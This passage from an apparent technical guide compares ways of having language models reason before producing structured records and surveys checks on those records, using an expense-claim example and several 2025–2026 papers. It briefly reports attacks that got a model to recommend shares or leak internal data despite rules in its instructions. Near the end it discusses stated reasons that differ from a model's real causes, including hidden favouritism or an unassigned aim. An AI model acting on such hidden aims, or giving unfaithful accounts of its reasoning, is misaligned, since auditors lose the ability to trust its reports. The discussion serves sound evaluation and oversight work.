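| Answer-only record | The schema applies from the first token and has no field for reasoning | One call, fewest tokens | The answer | The model has no room to work anything out |
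| Reasoning field in the record | The schema applies from the first token; the model writes its reasoning, then the answer | One call, plus the reasoning | Reasoning and answer in named fields | Weak models reason worse, and long records hit the token limit |
| Two-pass generation | The model answers in prose; a second call reads the prose and writes the record | Two calls, and the second has to read the draft | The record, and the draft if the program keeps it | The record differs from the draft |
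| Switch at a trigger token | The model writes prose until a set token comes up, and the schema applies from there | One call, plus the record | Prose and record in one output | The switch comes too early or never |
| Hidden reasoning, then a record | A reasoning model works out of sight, and the schema applies to its visible answer | One call, plus the hidden tokens | The record, and sometimes a summary of the reasoning | The deciding step appears nowhere in the record |

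### What an answer-only record rules out

An answer-only record for the claim would be `{"payment": 75.00}`. The model would have to sort the receipts, add them up and apply the cap before writing the first digit. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk with the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81. With only an answer field, a model wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it could write a prose draft first, it gave the right answer, x = 14.

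For some problems, the lack of room is a hard limit. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, prove this in four steps:

1. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. The number of operations it can do one after another for a single token therefore doesn't grow with the length of the input.
2. If the grammar allows only a finite set of answers, such as "yes" and "no", the number of tokens is also limited, and so is the length of the whole chain of operations.
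3. Computer scientists call the class of problems that fit within this limit TC⁰. They widely believe that it excludes some fairly ordinary problems, such as whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets of any size.
4. If the model may write intermediate steps, each token can store one step of a longer computation for later tokens to use. A suitably built model can then carry out the whole computation, at about one token per step.

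The remedy is to use a grammar that covers reasoning followed by the answer, rather than the answer alone. The proof concerns inputs of unlimited size, so it doesn't show that a model can't handle a claim with three receipts. It also doesn't cover a schema with a free-text reasoning field, because such a schema allows infinitely many outputs.

A model that obeys a prompt to answer in one word is just as limited as one that a mask restricts to one word, so the mask itself doesn't cause the limit. In tests where nine models wrote formulas for word problems without reasoning first, eight had scores with and without a mask that differed by no more than two points.

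### Switching from prose to the schema

CRANE is also the name of a decoding method that follows from the proof. The prompt and its worked examples teach the model to put every formula between double angle brackets. The mask turns on when the model opens a pair of brackets and off when the model closes them, so the model writes freely everywhere else.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, masked answer-only output got 29% of the formulas right using about 27 tokens. Ordinary prose reasoning also got 29% right, using 155 tokens, and 18% of its formulas had invalid syntax. CRANE got 38% right with 159 tokens. Across the nine models, CRANE beat ordinary prose reasoning by 2 to 10 points.

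CRANE works only if the model writes the brackets, and its mask also covers formulas in the middle of the reasoning. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, point out that the grammar in these tests had no function for rounding, so models misused one that cuts off decimals. Their own method, called In-Writing, applies the mask only once:

1. The model writes its reasoning in prose, with no mask.
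2. After each token, the program checks whether the model has produced a trigger token.
3. When a trigger comes up, the program discards it and starts to apply the schema.
4. The model writes the record with its own prose still in view.

The choice of trigger matters a great deal. One version switched at either an opening brace or the token that marks the end of the text. Because a brace can appear in the middle of mathematical notation, this version could cut the reasoning short, and it did over 30% worse on GSM8K than one that used only the end token. With the end token alone, the program adds a record at the point where the model would have stopped writing. This took only 5 to 20 extra tokens.

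A model that runs out of tokens before the trigger produces no record. The contract should count this as a failure, because forcing a record at that point would give an answer based on unfinished reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of extracting the answer from the same prose. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, searching for the phrase "answer is:" gave 66.2%, a second call to a larger model gave 74.7%, and the switch gave 77.9%. Because the prose was the same each time, the differences came from extraction rather than better mathematics. They also report results up to 32% better than CRANE's, but that comparison is weak because they scored their own outputs by hand and took CRANE's scores from the original paper, which used an automatic solver.

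In one of their examples, five dancers keep swapping partners, and the model has to say who Bob ends up with. In the second swap, the model's prose gives Bob the wrong partner, Lola instead of Sam. A later swap happens to cancel the mistake, so the prose ends with the right partner, Helga. The record is `{"final_answer": "A"}`, which is the option for Helga. Much like the wine record, it is valid and correct, so an auditor who sees only the record would miss the error in the prose.

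### Drafting first and constraining afterwards

Developers who can't control the decoder while the model is writing can use two calls instead. In Reddy and colleagues' version, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, a model first writes an unconstrained draft. In the second call, a model receives the original prompt and the draft, and writes the record under a mask.

The reason for the draft is that it makes the record's format less surprising to the model. Reddy and colleagues measure this with the allowed share α, the total probability of the allowed tokens at a given step (*Z* in the proof about masking). Each step has a cost of

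log(1/α)

in nats, a unit of information based on the natural logarithm. An allowed share of 0.1 costs 2.3 nats and one of 0.9 costs 0.1. The costs add up, so ten tokens at 0.1 come to 23 nats and ten at 0.9 to about 1. Faced with a mathematics problem, a model would usually begin with a word, so an opening brace is expensive. With a finished solution in front of it, the brace is a natural next token. For a one-billion-parameter model, the measured share rose from 0.46 to 0.82.

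A high cost doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. Reddy and colleagues give √(cost/2) as the largest possible effect. For a single token at 2.3 nats, this limit is over 100 percentage points, so it rules nothing out. Even one token at 0.1 nats allows a change of 23 points. The measure did correlate with correct records (0.71), but it was worse than a simple majority vote for choosing among drafts. With five drafts from a three-billion-parameter model, choosing by this measure gave 47% correct answers and voting gave 50%.

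The accuracy results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, are better evidence for the method. Scoring was strict, and the schema for direct records already had a field for steps, so the comparison is between reasoning inside the record and reasoning before it.

| Model | GSM8K, direct record | GSM8K, draft first | MATH500, direct record | MATH500, draft first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.2% | 39.0% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
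| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.4% | 73.9% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.6% | 91.3% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.4% | 95.2% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Some of the gain comes from extra tokens. When each method had a total of 600 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's gain on MATH500 shrank from 23 points to 3.4. The smallest model still gained 9.4 points with 900 tokens.

Writing a draft and then the record took 13% to 46% longer than writing the record directly, when run in batches on a single graphics processor. A commercial service would also charge for reading the prompt and the draft in the second call. The second model can be smaller than the first. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the draft and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the record, they scored about 91% on GSM8K, higher than the 14-billion-parameter model scored when writing the record directly.

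Reddy and colleagues blame the mask for the poor results of direct records, which contradicts Lee and colleagues' finding that most of the loss comes from asking for a format. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.4% in free text, 71.2% under lenient scoring when the prompt described the JSON, and 43.6% when a mask enforced it. Under strict scoring, requesting the JSON in the prompt alone gave 40.4%, so the mask didn't reduce the number of usable right answers. The draft helps whichever group is right about the mask.

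### Errors that the second call introduces

A second call can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Reddy and colleagues tested four models on MATH500 and found that when the draft was right, the final record was right in only 73% to 84% of cases. When the draft was wrong, the second call corrected it in 0.2% to 3.3% of cases. The second call was therefore much more likely to spoil a right draft than to correct a wrong one, although the whole procedure still beat direct records.

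Faulty scoring may account for some of these losses. In one published example, `total - n1 + n2` is marked incorrect although it equals the reference answer, `total + n2 - n1`. The loss also depends on the draft. When a small reasoning model wrote the drafts and another model converted them, accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.6%. The second model and its prompt also affect the loss, as Nguyen and colleagues found when their second call did badly on a set of medical diagnoses, so a developer can't assume a standard error rate for the conversion.

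The second call can also add steps that were missing from the first. Suppose the draft for the expense claim reads: "Dinner and lunch make 79.50. Wine does not count. The cap is 75.00, so pay 75.00." The full schema requires a rule for each receipt, so the second call enters P2, the rule that excludes alcohol. P2 is the right rule, but the draft never cites it. The model may have left out the wine because it didn't look like a meal, but an auditor reading the record would conclude that the model had applied P2.

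One precaution is to tell the second call to copy from the draft and enter null for anything the draft omits. Withholding the receipts would be stricter, but then the second call couldn't fill in the exact quotations. It is simpler to have the first call include the rule numbers in the draft.

### Comparing the draft with the record

A short test catches most changes to the answer. It works for both two-pass generation and a switch at a trigger token.

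1. Ask the model to end its prose with a fixed line, such as "Final payment: 75.00".
2. Have a program read the amount from this line and remove differences in notation, such as a euro sign or missing zeros. Using another model here could introduce the same kind of error again.
3. Compare the amount with `payment` in the record.
4. If they differ, repeat the second call once. If they still differ, pass the claim to a person along with both versions.

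A mismatch between the prose and the record shows that something went wrong but not where, so the program shouldn't automatically prefer the prose. In Nguyen and colleagues' October study, the four-letter limit sometimes led to the right answer in the record after a slip in the prose, as when the prose had "oya" and the record had "oyaa".

The program can compare the steps in the same way. Each decision in the record should match a decision in the draft, and each amount should appear in the draft or on a receipt. If a rule or assumption appears only in the record, the program should mark it as added by the second call.

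It also makes sense to run the test on claims with known answers before using the contract. Suppose the drafts are right for 180 of 200 claims, and the records are right for 171 of those 180 and for 2 of the other 20. Accuracy falls from 90% in the drafts to 86.5% in the records. It is more useful to know that the second call made nine right answers wrong, because a better prompt or model for that call might prevent those errors.

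### Which arrangement to use

The October study compared three of the arrangements, each using a mask and limits on the answer. The models solved GSM8K problems and did a harder version of the Last Letter task, in which they joined the last letters of eight names.

| Model | Task | Reasoning field | Two passes | Switch at trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K | 63.4% | 74.8% | 75.8% |
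| Qwen3-1.7B | Eight names | 0% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 90.9% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Eight names | 39.6% | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GSM8K | 91.9% | 92.6% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Eight names | 62.7% | 68.2% | 70.5% |

On the easier task, moving the reasoning out of the record helped the weakest model by about 12 points and the two stronger ones by 2 points or less. On the harder task, the stronger models gained about 8 points from the same change. The small model's result with a reasoning field is especially bad because about 96% of its records for the eight names were valid but none were right.

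The differences between two passes and the switch are less certain. Scores on the harder task varied by several points between prompts, and the second pass used Qwen3-32B, a much larger model than those used for the first. The models also wrote more when they reasoned in prose. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B used 285 tokens with the switch and 184 with a reasoning field.

There is less evidence on hidden reasoning followed by a record. Reddy and colleagues tested one small reasoning model on MATH500. It scored 63.2% in free text but 51.2% when a mask constrained the answer after its reasoning. Much larger commercial models may not have this problem, but a developer should compare the two settings before assuming that hidden reasoning makes the format harmless.

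These results suggest the following choices:

| Situation | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| A label or lookup that needs no intermediate steps | Answer-only record, with a pointer to the evidence |
| A capable model and a short task | A short reasoning field before the answer |
| A weak model or a long calculation, with control of the decoder | Prose, then a switch at the end token |
| A weak model or a long calculation, through a commercial service | Two passes, with the comparison test |
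| A reasoning model | Hidden reasoning, then a record with fields for evidence |

Where to put the reasoning can depend on what the audit is for. The arrangements that are best for accuracy put the reasoning outside the fields that a program checks. In the published tests of the switch, the record held little more than the answer, so all the reasoning stayed in prose.

If the finance department only wants to know whether a payment is right, this is a small loss. The model can reason in prose or out of sight, then fill in the full expense schema with a quotation, an amount and a rule for each receipt. Wherever the reasoning took place, a program can check those fields against the receipts and the policy. The fields serve as evidence for the payment, but they don't necessarily show how the model reached it.

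If the department wants to find out why the model keeps accepting wine, it needs to see the model's reasoning. A reasoning field is the easiest to search and compare across thousands of claims, and a capable model loses little by using one on a task this short. With a weaker model, the company can keep the prose draft next to each record and have someone read the drafts for claims that fail a check. Hidden reasoning is the worst choice for this purpose because the company may never see it. In all five arrangements, any visible reasoning may not be a faithful account of how the model reached its decision.

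## Checking the contents of a record

A valid record can still contain a wrong sum, a misapplied rule or a quotation that doesn't support the claim beside it. Five kinds of check can catch such errors. It makes sense to run the cheapest first, to avoid spending money on a model's assessment of a record that fails a simple arithmetic check.

| Check | Example from the expense claim | What runs it | What it can miss |
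|---|---|---|---|
| Types and ranges | `payment` is a number and not negative | A validator | Any plausible wrong value |
| Recomputation across fields | The counted amounts add up to the total | A short program | Wrong amounts, correctly added |
| Evidence pointers | The quoted line is on the receipt, and the cited rule allows the decision | A program with access to the receipts and the policy | A real quotation that doesn't support the claim |
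| Semantic support | "Set menu 48.00" is enough to show that the meal included no wine | A judge model | Anything the judge misreads |
| Formal proof | The payment follows logically from the receipts and the policy | A translating model and a solver | Translation errors and false premises |

Validators and short programs run in a fraction of a second and give the same result every time. A judge model (a language model that assesses another model's output) needs at least one extra call, and a formal proof usually needs several. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes assigning each step of a model's reasoning to a program, a language model or a person, depending on the step's type and difficulty.

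### Running the checks on the expense claim

Suppose the model writes the three expense records in the full schema. In the wine record, it counts the wine and cites P1, the rule that allows meals.

| Check | Sound record | Wine record | Mis-added record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types and ranges | pass | pass | pass |
| Counted amounts add up to the total | pass | pass | **fail** |
| Payment is the smaller of the stated total and the cap | pass | pass | pass |
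| Quotations and amounts match the receipts | pass | pass | pass |
| Policy allows each decision | pass | **fail** | pass |

Recomputing the total catches the mis-added record but doesn't show which number is wrong, since a lunch of 21.50 would also explain the total of 69.50. Comparing the record with the receipts shows that both amounts are right, so the error is in the sum.

The wine record passes recomputation because its three amounts add up to 101.50 and the cap reduces the payment to 75.00. Only the policy lookup catches the mistake. The program finds "Wine" in the quoted line, matches it against a list of alcoholic drinks and determines that P2 excludes it. The finance department could reasonably pay the 75.00 and log the error, because the same mistake would cause an overpayment on a claim below the cap.

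Rounding can make a correct record fail. Most programming languages store decimals in binary, so 0.1 plus 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. The program should convert every amount to whole cents before it compares totals.

The word list is the weakest part of this arrangement. A receipt for "Rioja 22.00" would get past a list that contains only "wine" and "beer". Longer lists help, but for many tasks nobody can write down all the relevant words in advance.

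### Auditing explanations of software flaws

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) applied checks of this kind to a much harder task, in which language models look for security flaws in C and C++ code. One common flaw is use-after-free, where a program releases a piece of memory and then uses it.

The study began with a hand audit of free-form explanations. Four models examined 64 pairs of functions, each a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and two security experts reviewed the models' explanations. The figures here come from the paper's tables because some figures in its abstract and text don't match the tables.

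| Model | Right verdict | Found the right type of flaw | Called both versions vulnerable | Cited outside knowledge | Made unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 16% | 44% | 2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 13% | 33% | 0% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 3% | 58% | 0% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 13% | 42% | 44% | 34% |

None of the models did well compared with guessing, which would give the right verdict half the time. Sonnet 5 often cited published security reports, and 61% of its outside claims were wrong. For one pair of versions, it called both vulnerable and cited a report about a different kind of flaw.

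The text of the paper reports that both versions were called vulnerable in up to 80% of pairs, but the highest figure in the table is 58%. The text also gives a range of 55% to 61% for wrong outside claims, while the table has only Sonnet's 61%, because the other models made too few such claims to count. According to the abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but no column of the table measures this.

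To make such explanations checkable, Hu and colleagues built an auditing tool called VERA. It requires the model to write a record with four blocks:

1. **Scope:** the relevant variables, their initial states and the operations on them.
2. **Trace:** each operation in order, the path through the code on which it happens and the resulting change of state. For memory, the states are null, allocated and freed.
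3. **Property audit:** for each type of flaw, whether the model found it.
4. **Conclusion:** the verdict, vulnerable or safe.

In their main example, a function removes an entry from a cache. It calls a helper, `cache_remove`, which only deletes a key from an index, although the comment beside the call suggests that it disposes of the whole entry. Further down, the function frees the entry and its name, then writes the name to a log, which is the real use-after-free. The model gave the right verdict but relied on the comment, so it placed the flaw at a line where the program had not yet freed anything.

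This mistake is easy to overlook in prose. In the record, the trace lists the entry as changing from allocated to freed at `cache_remove`, and the scope omits the two places where the code frees memory. A program can compare the trace and the scope with the code.

VERA has eight stages, each checking for one type of failure. The last column shows how many planted errors each stage found. The ranges cover five types of software flaw and, where a model runs the check, three judge models.

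| Failure | Example | What checks it | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope error | The record omits a variable or an operation | Program | 53–68% |
| External assumption | The model infers what a function does from its name | Model | 20–100% |
| Wrong state transition | Memory becomes "freed" where nothing frees it | Program | 100% |
| Alias error | Two names refer to the same memory, but only one becomes "freed" | Model | 17–100% |
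| Incomplete trace | The trace skips an operation between two steps | Program | 59–71% |
| Fabricated path | The trace uses a path that doesn't exist | Program | 100% |
| Reliance on dead code | The evidence is a line that can never run | Program | 44–91% |
| Inconsistent verdict | The audit finds a flaw but the verdict is "safe" | Program, with a model for the written rationale | 100% |

This stage tests whether every path in the trace also appears in the record's own list of paths. A model that lists a path the code doesn't have, and then uses it consistently, would pass. The perfect score for fabricated paths therefore doesn't show that every path exists in the code.

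VERA sorts each record into one of four outcomes: no error, minor errors, major errors or an incomplete record. A minor error is a warning about something the program can't confirm, such as the behaviour of a function whose code is missing from the input. This distinction is useful for any contract. For example, an expense record with a wrong sum should fail, but a person should review one with an unreadable receipt.

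### Planting errors to test the checks

The figures for planted errors come from mutation testing, which software engineers use to evaluate their tests. Nobody has a reliable list of the reasoning errors in real records, so the tester takes a record that seems sound, plants one known error and sees whether the right check detects it. For the expense claim, a program could change the total from 79.50 to 69.50 in one copy, change the rule for the wine from P2 to P1 in another and delete the wine in a third. Each copy should fail a particular check. If one passes, the developer has found a gap in the checks before it affects a real claim.

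Planting an error this way only works because the record has separate fields. It is harder in prose, where the altered sentence may be ambiguous or may clash with the surrounding text in several ways at once.

Hu and colleagues planted 13 kinds of error in records written by Claude Sonnet 5, producing 2,768 altered copies. They measured recall, the share of errors found by the stage meant to catch them, and the false-alarm rate, the share of copies that a stage wrongly flagged when the error was elsewhere. They then gave the same copies to judge models without any programs.

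They write that VERA matches or beats these judges at every stage run by a program, but their table is less favourable. GPT-4.1 did much worse than the programs at most stages and never found more than half of the wrong state transitions. But Mistral Large clearly beat the programs on scope errors and incomplete traces, finding at least 98% of the former and 94% of the latter with false-alarm rates of 2% or less. It was weaker at the stages for paths, dead code and verdicts, where it raised false alarms in 9% to 26% of cases. They also give VERA's recall for incomplete traces as 91.5% in the text but 59% to 71% in the table.

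Planted errors may also be easier for a program to find than natural ones. To address this, Hu and colleagues had three judge models list the errors in 3,000 unaltered records, without giving them any error types. The models reported 41,365 errors, and all but 21 fitted the eight types. The types therefore seem broad enough, but this doesn't show that the reported errors were real or that planted errors are as hard to detect as natural ones.

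### What the 87% result measures

In 86.8% of the cases where VERA's programs found an error, a judge model reading free-form text reported none. No human confirmed that the flagged cases were errors. The abstract says that VERA exposes 87% of the reasoning errors that judge models miss when they read free-form explanations, which the evaluation did not measure.

The comparison also involves two kinds of text, since VERA audited structured records and the judge was usually given prose explanations. A record that omits a variable fails the scope check, but a prose explanation can be good without mentioning every variable.

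The judge's instructions matter too. When Hu and colleagues told the judge to look for the eight types of failure one by one, it flagged nearly everything, and it agreed with VERA that an explanation contained some error in 78% to 91% of cases, depending on the model. These instructions didn't make it a better judge, because it flagged far too many incomplete traces, up to 97%. But the result shows that the 87% isn't a fixed property of judge models.

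Still, some of the missed errors are convincing. In one record, Sonnet 5 set a pointer to null, used it in the next step and then marked the code as free of null-pointer errors. VERA's program caught the contradiction, but the judge approved the analysis as a correct account of the bug.

### Flaws behind right and wrong verdicts

VERA flagged errors about as often when the verdict was right as when it was wrong:

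| Flagged error | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Scope error | 51% | 48% |
| Fabricated path | 23% | 22% |
| Incomplete trace | 31% | 31% |
| Wrong state transition | 39% | 39% |
| Inconsistent verdict | 64% | 59% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. The hand audit supports this, since the models usually failed to name the right flaw even when they gave the right verdict. But the table could also mean that many of the flagged errors were slips in filling in a complicated record and did not affect the verdict. If these errors had caused wrong verdicts, they should have been more common in the records with wrong verdicts.

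Either way, passing any one of these checks hardly changed the odds that the verdict was right. In the expense claim, by contrast, the payment depends directly on the total. A check on reasoning helps predict correctness only if the answer depends on the field it tests, so developers should measure that dependence instead of assuming it.

### When a judge model has to decide

VERA is weakest in the two areas that need a model to interpret meaning. The choice of judge model made more difference than any other part of this stage's design. On external assumptions, GPT-4.1 found 20% to 47% of the planted errors, DeepSeek-V3 found 41% to 55%, and Mistral Large found 90% to 100%.

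When errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber the real errors found. Suppose a company checks 1,000 statements, 50 of which have no support in their source. Its judge finds half of the unsupported statements and wrongly flags 10% of the others, rates close to DeepSeek's. The judge would flag 25 unsupported statements and 95 supported ones, so about four out of five flags a reviewer checked would be false alarms.

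Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each independently wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. If they are all wrong about the same sentences, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time.

Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Conflicted Records*, use models from different companies for this reason. They deal with generated text in which the same words seem to need both removal and preservation, such as a hiring recommendation that mixes an applicant's qualifications with a generalisation about age. Their system works as follows:

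1. One model lists passages that contain a stereotype, and another lists passages that are worth keeping. Every claim has an identifier, the passage, a category and a confidence score.
2. The two models read each other's lists and revise their own, for up to five rounds.
3. Three judge models vote on each claim.
4. A program checks the outcome. Every claim that wins the vote needs a matching instruction to keep, reword or remove the passage. The passages to keep must also differ enough from the passages to change.
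5. If the outcome fails, the system logs the conflict and falls back on a cautious answer instead of trying to repair it.

For the second part of step 4, the program divides the amount of text that the two sets share by the amount that appears in at least one of them. If both contain the same passage and nothing else, the result is 1, and anything above 0.85 fails. Subasi and Chudziak call this a semantic check, but it only compares wording, so two paraphrases of the same passage could pass. A partial conflict could also pass. For example, if the system is to remove two passages of equal length and also keep one of them, the result is only about 0.5, which passes despite the contradiction.

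They tested the value of the revision rounds on 50 questions about people with disabilities, in which the text doesn't settle the answer but a stereotype suggests one. The system sent 36 of these questions to the two opposing models. Of the outcomes, 83.3% passed the program's checks with repeated revision and 55.6% with a single round, a difference of ten questions. The printed confidence intervals overlap slightly (68.1% to 92.1% and 39.6% to 70.5%), contrary to the paper's claim that they don't. Stereotyped answers fell by 22 points with repeated revision and by 8 with a single round, so the extra rounds seem to have improved more than the pass rate.

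However, the system did worse than simpler methods at avoiding stereotypes. On 115 similar questions about age, the unaided model chose the stereotyped answer 51.3% of the time and the full system 40.0%. A prompt that warned about stereotypes reduced the rate to 24.4%. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the rate fell to zero because the model answered "can't be determined" to 108 questions. Subasi and Chudziak dismiss this as suppression rather than reasoning. But "can't be determined" is the right answer to these questions, so their objection needs evidence from questions that the text does answer, and this test had none. Their system leaves a trail of claims and votes that someone can inspect, but it loses some accuracy. In another test, it also turned 13 of 50 correct answers into hedged ones.

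### Contracts that hold and claims that are true

*From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) describes a system that writes investment briefings about five Korean corporate groups and leaves as little as possible to the model's judgement. Programs choose the company, the sources and the permitted factual claims, and the model only phrases the answer. Other programs then check that the answer has source links, includes the required content, reveals no internal data and doesn't recommend buying or selling shares.

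To test the checks, they took one valid scenario and made seven copies, each with a single fault, such as a missing claim, the wrong company or a broken link. The checks caught all seven faults, and only the check meant for each fault flagged it. This shows that the checks don't always pass, but one example of each fault is too few to estimate a detection rate, which is possible with the thousands of altered records for VERA.

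Ahn and Kim also ran 30 scenarios three times with each of three models, for 270 runs in total. The checks on parts that the programs control passed in every run. All the checks passed in only 198 runs, mainly because some answers lacked expected claims or required content. The design partly guarantees the perfect result for the program-controlled parts, since programs supply the links and write the log that the checks inspect.

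A separate experiment is better evidence for enforcing rules in code. Ahn and Kim gave one model the same rules in its instructions, then tried to make it recommend shares or reveal internal data. All 30 attempts succeeded when the model's answers went straight to the reader, but none succeeded when the program checked them first, because it replaced faulty answers with ones built from a template.

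These checks don't test whether the claims are true, as Ahn and Kim acknowledge. In the fixed scenarios, all 109 expected references led to an approved claim. One of these claims is that Samsung Electronics' revenue for 2024 was 300.9 trillion won. If someone had entered 309.0 instead, the reference would still have worked and every check would still have passed.

### Translating reasoning into logic

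Formal methods promise more than spot checks, because a proof covers every step between the premises and the conclusion. The difficulty is that someone, or some model, first has to translate the reasoning into a formal language. In Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, a language model does the translation and a program called a solver does the logic. For each step of a chain of thought, the method works like this:

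1. The model translates the step into a logical formula. If it lacks a suitable term, it adds one and tries again, up to three times. After that, it marks the step as untranslatable.
2. The solver tests whether the formula contradicts what is already established. If so, the step fails.
3. The solver tests whether the formula follows from what is already established. If so, the step passes.
4. Otherwise, the model looks for missing premises in the source or in common sense, and the solver tests whether the step follows once they are added.
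5. A judge model can then assess whether the premises themselves are acceptable.

Their example concerns Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent. The step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" doesn't follow from his year of birth alone, so the model supplies a premise: a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. In symbols, with *x* for a person and *y* for a year:

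∀*x*, *y*: age(*x*, *y*) ≤ *y* − birthYear(*x*)

Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows. The solver can then use the source's rule that a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for benefits to derive that Charlie qualifies.

The example also shows how easily a formula can fail to match the words it represents. Feng and colleagues write that the step "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict the premise, but an age of 14 satisfies both "at most 18" and "at most 15". The solver would therefore find the step unsupported, not contradictory. It would find a contradiction only if another premise set a minimum age above 15.

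A failed translation is at least visible. The first attempt at the step about Charlie's age failed because the vocabulary had no term for age or the current year. A well-formed formula with the wrong meaning is worse. If the model translated "Alcohol is excluded" as a rule about spirits, the solver could produce a valid proof that the wine counts.

A chain of reasoning passes if every step follows from acceptable premises, and precision is the share of passing chains that reach the right answer. Coverage is low outside artificial puzzles.

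| Task | Chains that pass | Precision | Accuracy of all chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing the check is informative for logic puzzles, but for biomedical questions it raises the chance of a right answer by only about three percentage points. In tax law, 80% of the answers were right but only 13.2% were both right and verified, so a company that rejected every unverified answer would discard most of the correct ones. A chain may fail because its reasoning is bad, or because the model couldn't translate a sound step or find premises for it.

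A proof also depends on its premises being true. A judge model found that 87% to 96% of the premises taken from the source were supported, depending on the task, and it accepted 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises. A model could justify the wine by adding the premise that a drink with dinner is part of the meal, and the judge would be the only check on that premise.

*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) uses types instead of full logic. GPT-5 writes its solution to a school mathematics problem as a series of operations, such as additions and divisions. A program checks that each operation gets the right kind of input, so it can reject a sum of dollars and apples. It also checks whether a chain of valid operations connects the numbers in the problem to the answer.

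Under the stricter of two settings, 91.6% of accepted solutions were right, compared with 42.4% of rejected ones. The looser setting accepted more solutions, and 87.2% of those were right. The check is therefore a useful filter, but it rejects many right answers and accepts some wrong ones. The table covers 1,200 solutions, although three attempts at each of 199 problems should give 597.

Type checking wouldn't catch the mistake with the wine. Dinner, lunch and wine are all amounts in euros, so adding them is well typed. The mistake is in deciding what to add, which depends on what the policy means.

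### Omissions and unrecorded reasoning

These methods can test only what the model puts in the record. If the model decided to count the dinner because the restaurant's name sounded respectable, but wrote "P1" in the `rule` field, the checks would compare the dinner with P1 and find nothing wrong. Different tests are needed for faithfulness, which is whether the stated reason was the real one.

Omissions are a more practical problem. Suppose the model leaves the wine out of the record. The total is 79.50, the payment is 75.00, and every quotation and rule in the record is correct. The record passes recomputation and the policy lookup, even though it doesn't show that the model considered the wine. If the model left out the lunch, the record would be just as consistent, but the employee would get 48.00 euros instead of 75.00.

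The remedy is to make completeness part of the contract. The finance department, for example, requires every receipt to appear exactly once. The program has to take its list of receipts from the input, because a list taken from the record could be missing the same receipts that the model left out elsewhere in the record.

Completeness is much harder to check when the input has no ready-made list. VERA's scope check extracts the variables and operations from the code, but it treats operations it can't confirm from the code alone as warnings, which is one reason it found only 53% to 68% of planted scope errors. Hu and colleagues also point out that a model that writes sparse records may appear more reliable than it is, because its records contain less that can fail a check. Developers who compare models by the number of failed checks should therefore also compare how much each model recorded.

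## Whether the record shows how the model reached its answer

Every check so far compares the record with something outside the model, such as the receipts, the policy or the rules of arithmetic. None of them tests what caused the model to write 75.00, so the sound record would pass them all even if the model had determined the payment before writing the record.

Putting the reasons in separate fields before the answer allows the answer to depend on them but doesn't guarantee that it will. When the model reaches `payment`, it can use the total it has just written, but it can also work from the receipts and the policy, which are still in its context. Neither the schema nor constrained decoding makes it use the total.

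Fields can even make the account less accurate. The `rule` field has to contain P1, P2 or `no_rule_fits`, so a model that excluded the wine out of habit, without applying any rule, will probably pick P2. In prose, it could have given no reason at all. (A second pass can add a reason in the same way.)

Faithfulness involves two separate questions: whether the answer depends on the record, and whether the record includes everything the answer depends on. Suppose an employee's job title makes the model more likely to accept an unclear receipt. The model marks the dinner `count`, adds up the counted items and pays the total. The payment depends on the record, but the record doesn't mention the job title.

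### Justification or causal account

How much this matters depends on what the record is for. One view treats it as a justification, much like a proof in mathematics, which stands or falls by its steps however its author found it. For an expense claim, the argument goes like this:

1. The company owes a payment if the receipts and the policy support it.
2. The record names the receipts, rules and sums, and anyone can check these without knowing what produced them.
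3. If every check passes and nothing relevant is missing, the receipts and the policy support the payment.
4. The company can therefore pay, whatever happened inside the model.

The other view treats the record as evidence about the model:

1. An auditor wants to know how the model will treat other claims, and whether it favours some employees or pursues an aim that nobody gave it.
2. That depends on what actually causes the model's decisions.
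3. A stated reason can be a good reason without being the cause.
4. Checking the stated reasons therefore can't answer the auditor's question. The auditor needs evidence about causes.

The case for justification depends on whether the checks can determine the right answer. They nearly can when the amounts are printed and the cap is fixed, but not when the policy leaves room for judgement. With the unclear "Set menu" receipt, for example, the model can defensibly make an assumption and count the dinner, or answer `cannot_decide`. A model that gave managers the benefit of the doubt and sent everyone else's claims to review could produce thousands of acceptable records, none of which would reveal the favouritism on its own.

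An auditor can often find out how a model behaves without knowing why, which also weakens the case for a causal account. To look for favouritism, for example, the auditor can change the job title on a few hundred claims and compare the payments, without reading the model's reasoning. But this test only covers influences the auditor thinks of and situations the auditor can stage, so it could miss a hidden aim that affects decisions only in other situations.

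| Use of the record | View that fits | What to rely on |
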